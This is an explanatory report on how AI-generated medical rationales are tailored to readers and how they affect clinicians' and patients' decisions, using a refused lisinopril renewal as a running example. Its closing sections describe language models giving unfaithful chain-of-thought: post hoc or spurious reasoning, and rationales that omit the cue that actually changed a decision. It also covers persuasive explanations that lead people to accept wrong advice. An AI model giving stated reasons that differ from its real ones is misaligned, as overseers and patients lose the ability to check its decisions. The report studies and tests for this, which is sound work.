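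Kass and Finin's program, GUMAC, worked with an investment adviser. The adviser asks one user for his yearly income, and he lists his salary, his wife's earnings and the return on their investments. GUMAC infers that he knows what counts as income. A second user in the same financial position gives only his salary, and the adviser has to ask whether he is married and whether his wife works. Both should get the same recommendation, to buy growth stocks, but Kass and Finin would explain it differently to each. The explanation for the first user can skip how the adviser worked out his need for income, while the one for the second should go through it in small steps. They wrote these explanations by hand, because GUMAC built the user models but did not generate explanations.

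What a person leaves out is weaker evidence of what he knows than what he mentions. Kass and Finin list several reasons why a user might leave out a fact, including that he does not think it relevant or assumes the system can manage without it. A patient who never mentions his potassium level may know nothing about it or reasonably assume that the clinic has the result.

Newer systems such as *ExPerT* (2026) draw on more evidence, estimating a person's expertise from both the wording of each question and how they type. *ExPerT* restructures explanations for novices to make them easier to follow and uses formal theory for experts. In medicine, such a system might classify a retired nurse with arthritis as a novice because of slow typing. It is safer to use the estimate to choose words and examples than to decide which facts a patient sees.

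### Leaving things out and getting them wrong

A developer can shorten a rationale by omitting parts of it or by replacing them with something simpler that is not quite true. Omission reduces what Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call completeness, the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system. Replacement reduces soundness, the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of that system.

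They tested the difference on 17 people without a computing background, using a song recommendation program that combined 100 decision trees. Some participants saw a sound explanation, which was a sample of those trees. Others saw a less sound one, a much simpler tree that imitated the program's choices using a single feature, such as loudness. The researchers also varied completeness, for instance by including or leaving out an overview of how the program selected artists and songs.

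Participants given explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete achieved three of the four best scores for understanding the program. Those given sound but incomplete explanations scored among the worst. People given complete but unsound explanations thought them well worth the effort of reading, yet trusted them least. One complained that the program kept returning to loudness. Each group had four or five people, so these results are only suggestive.

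Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to sacrifice soundness before completeness when users will not read a full explanation. This may work for music, where a listener who misunderstands a recommendation loses little, but it is bad advice for the lisinopril service. Blaming the refusal on the man's two drugs, for instance, would cover more of his medical situation than citing the potassium limit alone, but it would be false. Designers should shorten a medical rationale by leaving out only facts that would not affect what the reader does.

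### Studies of clinicians with different experience

Designers disagree on whether novices need more detail or less. Wallis and Shortliffe's program omits the technical steps for novices. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of AI help with test-taking, instructs its language model to give novices more detailed, step-by-step explanations and experts succinct ones. The two approaches are compatible if detail covers both the number of steps and how technical they are, since a novice may need more steps in plainer terms.

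Interviews with clinicians give some support to this view. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They concluded that junior staff benefit more from detailed explanations, while senior staff mainly want one when the software disagrees with them. However, only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three were junior. Seven asked for explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and nine wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) also suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail, though some feared information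 overload.

Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians' experience changes how much they benefit from AI help. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics took about as long over a case with the software as without it. Those with five years' experience or less were about 32% faster with it, but the researchers call this only a potential trend. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports nine studies in which AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. These studies measured the effect of AI help as a whole, not the effect of matching the rationale to the reader, so they don't show that junior doctors need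 a separate version of the rationale. Offering a longer rationale as an option is easier to defend than choosing the rationale by job title.

The version people find easiest to use may also not be the most informative. *EviGen* (2026) asked seven medical students to rate three kinds of output. A language model's free-form explanation scored 83.6 out of 100 for usability. A version that added evidence scores and warnings from an automated checker got 70.0, and the evidence alone got 30.7. But the students rated the version with scores and warnings highest for informativeness, usefulness for action and trust. Seven students are too few to settle which format is best, but the poor rating for the evidence alone suggests that giving clinicians the underlying data is no substitute for a rationale.

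### Studies of patients and plain language

Language models can adjust the difficulty of a text on request. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) trained a model to write medical text for a chosen school grade, and its text was clearer and more accurate than GPT-4's at the second- and fifth-grade levels. Without such control, models may write text that is too hard to read. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), explanations of diagnoses became harder to read as the user's education rose, and they generally exceeded the sixth- to eighth-grade level that health authorities commonly recommend. One model, however, wrote at about a grade 6.8 level for users with a high school education or less.

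School-grade readability formulas measure only surface features of a text, such as sentence length. The Flesch–Kincaid grade is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. "Your potassium is too high" and "Your potassium is not high" each have five words and eight syllables, so both score 5.2. A service could therefore meet its readability target and still tell a patient the opposite of their result.

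Testing what readers have understood is more useful. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 people trained to play patients. Each read a hospital discharge letter and a plain-language version by GPT-4, in random order, and answered open questions with the text still available. For each of three cases, physicians had listed 24 safety-related points, such as changes to medicines and warning symptoms. With the plain-language letter, participants stated 45.7% of the points in full and missed 24.3%. With the hospital letter, they stated 38.5% in full and missed 34.8%. The gain was largest for medication, where the share stated in full rose from 50.8% to 66.9%.

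These figures slightly overstate the benefit of the plain letters. GPT-4 left five of the 72 safety points out of the plain letters, and the researchers excluded those five from the results for both versions. If they had counted them, and participants had found them in the hospital letters as often as the other points, the gain in fully stated points would have been about 4 percentage points rather than 7. Most of the participants whose education the researchers recorded had a university degree, so the results may not apply to the patients who struggle most with hospital letters.

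Many other studies ask people what they think of a simplified text. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that 45 of 49 respondents would use its diabetes tool in future. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised experiments, but they aimed to measure perceived understanding, and someone who has misread a clear sentence will also report having understood it. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomised trials with neurosurgery patients, which should give better evidence about real consultations.

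The phone app Patiently AI simplifies medical notes and also adapts them for a child, teenager, adult or carer, in a friendly, informative or reassuring tone. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026), the developer's own evaluation, reports that the rewriting lowered the average reading level from grade 10.6 to 7.6. Fifteen health professionals each judged the same ten explanations. They considered the text clinically safe in 131 of the 150 judgements (87.3%) and thought it contained something unsafe or misleading in the other 19. Patients answered 98.1% of comprehension questions correctly, but they had also seen the original notes, so the score does not show what they learned from the app.

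### Showing the short version first

Developers can avoid some guesswork by showing everyone a short rationale and letting readers open more detail. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes three layers for a tool that classifies such reviews: a plain-language summary, the passages that influenced the result, and a ranked list of factors. The tool's designers have not yet tested these layers. The FDA similarly advises showing clinicians the most important information first.

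Layered explanations work well for the lisinopril refusal because the man, the clinician and an auditor can each stop reading at a different point. But many people never open the later layers. Participants in the music study read the explanation of the song for almost every recommendation but seldom looked at the overview of the whole process. Half of those who used the overview went on to describe the process correctly, though. Very few people may therefore see a warning in the second layer.

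### When tailoring becomes persuasion

Wallis and Shortliffe say one purpose of an explanation is to persuade users to accept unexpected advice. Kass and Finin want justifications to be convincing, and observe that this depends partly on which premises and kinds of argument the listener already accepts. An analogy might convince someone who would reject a stricter proof. Fitting the argument to the listener is good teaching if it is done honestly. If the man is likely to ignore the referral, telling him that high potassium can stop his heart may be the best way to get him to act.

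The danger comes from how a developer chooses between versions. Suppose the service tests two messages and keeps the one that produces fewer complaints. The first says the blood sample may have been faulty, and the second replaces that sentence with one about the heart. The second would probably produce fewer complaints because it gives patients less to dispute. Although every sentence in it is true, it would be worst for the patients whose results were wrong. A reassuring tone could cause the opposite problem if it led a patient with a dangerous potassium level to delay a test.

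A highly rated explanation may still not help people understand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study outside medicine, explanations that language models rated highly gave learners no advantage over working alone. Short explanations by human experts, which focused on the main rule, did help the learners who started out stronger. To inform patients about a refusal, a developer should choose the message that leaves most of them able to state the reason for it, what might make it wrong and what to do next. The developer can then tailor the vocabulary, order and examples for different patients, but should keep the facts that count against the recommendation.

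### A consistency rule for shorter versions

A shorter version may leave out parts of the full record, but it must not contradict the record or omit anything that would change its reader's decision.

To apply the first half of the rule, a developer checks each statement in the short version against the record, because language models can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. When they asked the same question twice, the answers agreed on the direction of the evidence only 76.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative, such as whether a treatment was safe or dangerous. In longer conversations, where the user kept pressing one view, agreement was 70.7% when the two conversations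 pressed opposite views and 78.4% when both were positive.

In that study, wording the questions plainly or technically made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for plain-language rationales, but Yun and colleagues didn't vary the reading level of the answers. They used another model to assess agreement, and it could classify the evidence as uncertain, so some of the disagreements were probably mild.

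The second half of the rule is harder to apply, because what would change a decision depends on the reader. GPT-4's discharge letters broke this part of the rule when they omitted points that physicians considered essential for patients to manage their own care. A developer can test for such omissions by giving one group of readers the short version and another the full version, then asking both what they would do. If more people with the short version say they would keep taking a drug without asking anyone, that version probably omits something important. The full version could also have confused its readers, so the developer would need to ask readers why they chose as they did.

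The single-line refusal at the start fails the second half of the rule because it leaves out what to do about the remaining tablets. The full trace is longer but fails for the same reason. Developers should therefore compare every version with a record that includes the advice and options as well as the software's steps.

The shortest message that passes for him is about half as long as the full one:

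> We have not renewed your lisinopril because your potassium was 5.8 on 3 November, above our software's limit of 5.5. The result could be wrong, so a clinician will decide whether to repeat the test or change your medicines. Ask a pharmacist today whether to keep taking your lisinopril and spironolactone. Reply if you need a short supply of tablets, have had a newer blood test or want to object. If you faint, feel very weak or notice an irregular heartbeat, get emergency help.

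The clinician can decide what to do next from much less, because she already knows the dangers of high potassium, the ways a sample can go wrong and the alternatives to a refusal:

> The lisinopril renewal was withheld because the patient's potassium was 5.8 on 3 November, above the limit of 5.5, and no repeat test is on record. The patient also takes spironolactone. Kidney function, symptoms and the number of tablets left are unknown.

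## What rationales do to people's decisions

The two short messages about the lisinopril are based on the assumption that a reader who sees the potassium result, its date and the limit will notice if the service has made a mistake. The FDA's criterion of independent review is based on much the same assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people right and wrong advice, with and without reasons, and recording their decisions.

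### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as a person's ability to accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. Someone who follows every recommendation, or ignores every one, does only half of this. A single accuracy score combines both abilities, so it can rise while one of them gets worse.

In a hypothetical example, clinicians review 100 prescription renewal requests. Software recommends renewing or withholding the drug for each request, and is correct for 90 of them. Some clinicians see only the recommendation, and others also see a persuasive rationale.

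| | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 90 | 72 (80%) | 81 (90%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 7 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 79 | 85 |

With the rationale, clinicians make six more correct decisions, but they let through six of the software's ten mistakes instead of three. The average improves only because the software's advice is right much more often than it is wrong. If the software were right about 75 requests and the clinicians' habits stayed the same, the two groups would make the same number of correct decisions. If it were right about fewer, the rationale would lower the average.

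The clinic would also need to know what the mistakes were. The nine extra cases in which clinicians followed correct advice might have spared patients a short delay, while one of the three extra mistakes might have been a renewal for someone with a potassium level of 6.2.

### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

A 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues was an early sign that explanations might not help people catch mistakes. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations. These explanations were visual and did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, but reasons in ordinary language might have worked better.

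*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two experiments that tested written reasons. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph once with AI help and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten of the 12.

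Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, a written explanation by GPT-4V (a language model that can interpret images), or nothing more. The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that prediction, so its explanations were all post hoc rationales.

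With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for each kind of help.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help rank in the same order in both columns. This suggests that the explanations made people follow the AI more, whatever it predicted. If they had helped people tell good advice from bad, the losses should have shrunk as the gains grew. The size of the increase in following the AI is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the loss was 4.8 points larger with written explanations than with the bare prediction (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

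Written explanations still produced the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. If it had been right about only six, and people had reacted in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and the prediction alone by 3.0.

One of the misleading explanations concerned an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. A lay reader could look at the photograph, see some unevenness and conclude that the explanation was right. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. To catch such a mistake, a reader has to know how much unevenness is normal, which the explanation does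 not include.

According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), participants trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, and when the AI was wrong, written explanations often made them more confident in the wrong answer.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was correct about 80% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with either kind of help.

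The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy much better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could matter in practice, because a physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is limited evidence that expertise protects people, because almost nine in ten of their unaided first choices were already wrong, and swapping one wrong diagnosis for another doesn't lower accuracy. They also passed over a lot of good advice. Even with AI help, only about a third of their first choices were correct, far below the AI's own accuracy. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

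### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues published a more encouraging result in April 2026, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

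One group worked without AI. The other three each received one type of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the ranked list, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the brief diagnosis.

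Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 for the brief output and 13 for the first item on the ranked list. Each case makes up 5 points of a group's average, so the one extra correct diagnosis could explain much of the 7.2-point advantage over the brief output.

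The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When their statistical model accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the chain-of-thought group was still ahead of both other AI groups. But the chain of thought had no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the brief diagnosis.

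Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second check leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference. The objection is reasonable because radiologists in every group got most of the remaining cases right. But the remaining cases are the only ones in which the format changed and the correctness of the advice did not. The advantage over the brief diagnosis was also not significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

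How often radiologists accepted wrong advice is a more direct test of whether they caught errors. The chain-of-thought group gave the same answer as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases where GPT-4 was wrong. The group shown a brief diagnosis did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of such cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. So the longer reasoning did not help radiologists reject more wrong diagnoses than the brief diagnosis did. Radiologists shown the ranked list did much worse, agreeing with its wrong first choice in at least 63.3% of cases.

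When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists agreed with it more often if it came with a chain of thought (at least 90.8%) than if it came with the brief output (81.2% to 90.1%). Agreement with correct diagnoses was slightly higher when the chain of thought was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). Many of these radiologists may have known the answer anyway, but the figures are not evidence that they were checking each step.

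The brief output averaged 63 words and the chain of thought 189 words. The brief output sometimes included a few reasons along with the diagnosis, so to some extent the experiment compared a short rationale with a long one.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers produced the rationales. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V explained diagnoses that another model had already made, so its explanations could not improve them. In the radiology study, the researchers told GPT-4 to write its reasoning as part of its answer, which may have improved its diagnoses. The radiologists could have benefited from this without reading the reasoning. The reasoning may or may not have shown what led to the diagnosis.

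The readers also had different knowledge. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the stronger effect on lay people, although the two groups in the dermatology study did different tasks.

The two headline figures also cover different sets of cases. The 12.2-point gain is an average over cases in which most of the advice was right, while the 21.1-point loss comes only from cases in which the advice was wrong. The findings are closer when compared case by case. Written reasons often led people to accept right advice, but neither experiment showed that they helped people reject more wrong advice than a bare or brief diagnosis did.

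Both experiments used old models. Spitzer and colleagues collected their data in late 2025, but with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes, so people who follow them will probably do better on average than these participants. The experiments cannot show whether readers would catch the remaining mistakes, which may be subtler and come with better-written reasons. Readers may also stop looking for mistakes if they seldom see one.

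*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians' trust in a newer model, OpenAI's o3, matched its accuracy better when it worked as an agent, using tools whose results they could verify, than when it only reasoned. They still trusted a wrong output from the agent in 49 cases. The agent may have done better because the result of a search or calculation is easier to check than an argument.

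### When the evidence seems to support a wrong answer

Sources might be a better safeguard than arguments, because a physician can read them herself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician was given 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical texts, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

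The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. To measure reliance, the researchers counted only the decisions in which following or rejecting the advice could make a difference. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

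Whether physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers depended heavily on its citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Apparent support also had a good effect, as physicians accepted corrections 76.9% of the time with it and 34.0% without it.

The physicians reasonably gave the citations some weight, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without proving the answer. For instance, a guideline's statement that lisinopril can raise potassium does not establish that a clinic should withhold it from a particular patient.

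These results come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A physician who already doubted her answer may have judged the passages more generously, so her doubt rather than the citation might explain why she switched. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show how much of the overall gain came from the citations.

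Other studies show how much the effect of explanations varies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

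Explanations do not always make clinicians more credulous. Of the 57 studies in a scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten reported that clinicians relied too much on AI or showed a related bias, but two found that reliance hardly changed when researchers added explanations or fitted the software better into clinical work. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly every kind of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give to advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

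Clinicians may be less accurate when software is wrong because it misleads them, or because those cases are harder to diagnose. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI system diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The researchers see this as a sign of automation bias, but a fair comparison would be with how clinicians do on the same cases without help.

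Clinicians may not treat a rationale as a test of the software. The intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed were not very concerned when two methods gave different explanations for an alert, as long as the alert was accurate. But the researchers showed them only accurate alerts. A nurse on a ward does not yet know whether an alert is accurate, and conflicting explanations might be a useful sign that it is not.

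### Asking for the user's judgement first

One proposed remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the software's. A clinician who has already decided to repeat the blood test can compare that decision with a recommendation to withhold the drug. If she reads the recommendation and its reasons first, she may look only for evidence that supports them.

Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's advice before their first answer and others only afterwards. The order made no difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians, but it may have affected how they used the advice. The share of participants who answered correctly only when the AI was right was higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, in the group with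 written explanations.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the university department of the study's lead author, gives this result more weight. It describes the order as mattering almost as much as who was judging the photographs. That claim rests on a crude measure. Each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, and the measure counts physicians as deferring to the AI even if they would have misdiagnosed those photographs anyway.

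*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians could consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or only after giving their own answers. Clinicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI from the start and 82% when they answered first, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the clinicians who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher.

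The comparison of average scores is evidence against always making the clinician go first, but it does not settle which order is safer. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so clinicians who copied it would have done well, and the averages do not show which group was better at catching the AI's mistakes.

The trial also found a problem with the usual way of asking for a second opinion. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 was told to analyse the case independently, but it appeared to copy their answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where it had not been given a clinician's answers. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Developers can prevent the problem by having the software store its answer before it receives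 the clinician's.

Good advice can also be less useful to clinicians who have already formed their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. Zewe's article suggests that the software could respond to the clinician's hypothesis with other conditions to consider, instead of a longer argument for its own choice.

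*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice, reduces excessive reliance but makes software less pleasant or convenient to use. Training does not fully replace these methods. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who had learned about AI's strengths and weaknesses still showed automation bias.

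Clinicians also need the skill to judge a case before they see the software's answer. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* mentions a study in which endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. If clinicians lose skill in this way, their first answers will be a weaker check on the software. Regularly asking for those answers might help them keep the skill, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

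For the lisinopril referral, the clinic could show the clinician the potassium result, its date and the man's drugs, and ask what she would do before showing her the service's decision and reasons. Doing this for every routine renewal would probably irritate clinicians until they clicked through it, so the clinic should keep it for decisions where a mistake could cause serious harm. The clinic could also test its clinicians on invented cases that include wrong recommendations, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. If a new rationale raises their average score but lowers that count, the clinic should not treat it as a safety measure.

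The man, by contrast, probably cannot judge whether someone with his potassium level should take lisinopril, but he can supply facts without medical training. In its message, the service gives its reasons before asking him about newer blood tests. It could ask for the date of his last test first. If he then gave a date after 3 November, staff would know to look for a newer result, even if the explanation would have convinced him.

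## Whether the stated reason is the real reason

A newer blood test helps the man only if the service refused him because of his potassium. If he sends in a normal result and the service still withholds his lisinopril, the reason it gave him was wrong or incomplete. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale names what actually caused the output. Nobody can judge faithfulness from the wording alone, so a tester has to know how the software reached its decision, or change the record and see whether the decision changes.

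### Faithfulness, accuracy and plausibility

A rationale can be faithful without being convincing, and either kind can accompany a right or wrong decision. The table gives an invented example of each combination, using the man and the woman whose potassium is 6.2.

| Decision and rationale | Plausible to the reader | Implausible to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Right and faithful | The service withholds the drug because potassium is 5.8, and reports this. | The service withholds the drug because the man uses a salt substitute, and reports this. He doubts that it could matter. |
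| Right and unfaithful | The service withholds the drug because the request was late, but cites the potassium of 5.8. | The service withholds the drug because potassium is 5.8, but cites the man's postcode. |
| Wrong and faithful | The service withholds the drug because of a result of 5.8, and reports this. The sample was faulty and his potassium is normal. | The service withholds the drug at 5.2 because of a mistyped limit of 5.0, and reports the limit. |
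| Wrong and unfaithful | The service renews the woman's drug because she asked on time, but cites her well-controlled blood pressure. | The service renews the woman's drug because she asked on time, but describes 6.2 as a normal level. |

An implausible rationale for a wrong decision is useful because it prompts a pharmacist to check the decision. The rationale for the woman's renewal is the most dangerous kind, plausible but unfaithful, because it gives nobody a reason to open her record.

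Many real cases fall between these. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. If the service refused the man because his potassium was high and his request was late, a message that mentions only the potassium is partly faithful.

### How a model's reasons come apart from its answer

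A language model writes piece by piece, choosing each piece through a vast number of small calculations on the text before it. Developers train the model to produce likely text, and then to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Neither kind of training requires the model's stated reason for an answer to match the calculations that produced the answer.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways a chain of thought can fail to match the model's actual reasoning. One is post hoc reasoning, as when the lisinopril model reaches a refusal as soon as it processes the late request, and then writes about potassium. The other is a spurious chain, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. For example, the model might write that the man's potassium is acceptable for now but still refuse his request.

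*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a way to check whether an answer depended on the reasoning written before it, by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after ten, the last nine probably made no difference. Those sentences could still be faithful, because a model might decide to refuse as soon as it sees the potassium result and then write a paragraph that correctly gives potassium as the reason.

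Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found post hoc reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models thousands of pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. One pair compared the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, but wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. The paper prints one example of each answer. In the first, the model reasoned from the hemispheres, and in the second, it argued that the comparison meant little for places on different continents.

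A habit of answering no seems to have determined which argument the model gave. The researchers also found signs of such biases inside a model before the reasoning began, though they accept that different wording may simply lead a model to recall different facts. By their criteria, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. A clinic could run the same check by asking its model whether to renew a prescription and, separately, whether to withhold it.

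### Three tests on the lisinopril refusal

Suppose a language model refuses the renewal and cites five facts: the man's potassium of 5.8, his spironolactone, his age, his lisinopril dose and the date of his blood test. A tester makes copies of his record, changes one fact in each and runs the service again on each copy. These results are invented.

| Change to the record | Did the rationale cite the fact? | New decision |
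|---|---|---|
| Potassium lowered to 4.5 | Yes | Renew |
| Spironolactone removed | Yes | Withhold |
| Age removed | Yes | Withhold |
| Lisinopril dose removed | Yes | Withhold |
| Date of blood test removed | Yes | Withhold |
| Late request made punctual | No | Renew |

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) scores this kind of test by dividing the number of cited facts whose removal changes the answer by the total number of cited facts. Here the score is 1/5, or 0.2, because removing only one of the five cited facts changed the answer.

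The score leaves out the late request, which the rationale never cited. To include it, the tester could calculate the share of decision-changing facts that appear in the rationale, which here is 1/2. This figure matters more to the man because he may be late again if he doesn't know that lateness counts, whereas padding wastes his time. It is also harder to measure, because the tester has to guess which of the hundreds of uncited facts in a record to test.

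Another test adds a cue that should not matter. The tester takes the record of a patient with a potassium level of 4.5, whose prescription the service renews, and adds the line "The receptionist thinks you will refuse this one." If the service now refuses and cites the patient's spironolactone, its rationale omits the cue that changed the decision.

The tester can also reword the record without changing its meaning, such as by replacing "potassium" with "serum K". The decision and the reasons should stay the same. The Jaccard index, one measure of overlap, divides the number of reasons two rationales share by the number of distinct reasons across both. If one rationale lists potassium, spironolactone and age, and the other lists potassium and kidney function, they share one of four distinct reasons, so the index is 0.25. A high index shows only that the stated reasons are stable, since a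 model could always cite potassium when its real reason for refusing is lateness.

Removing one fact at a time fails when either of two facts would be enough to cause the refusal. Suppose the man's record contains both the potassium result of 5.8 and a nurse's note that his potassium is high. The service still refuses if the tester removes only one of them, so both score zero even though potassium was the whole reason. Jiang and colleagues point out that a tester using this method cannot tell an unnecessary step from a redundant one. The tester would have to remove facts together as well, and five facts can make 31 combinations.

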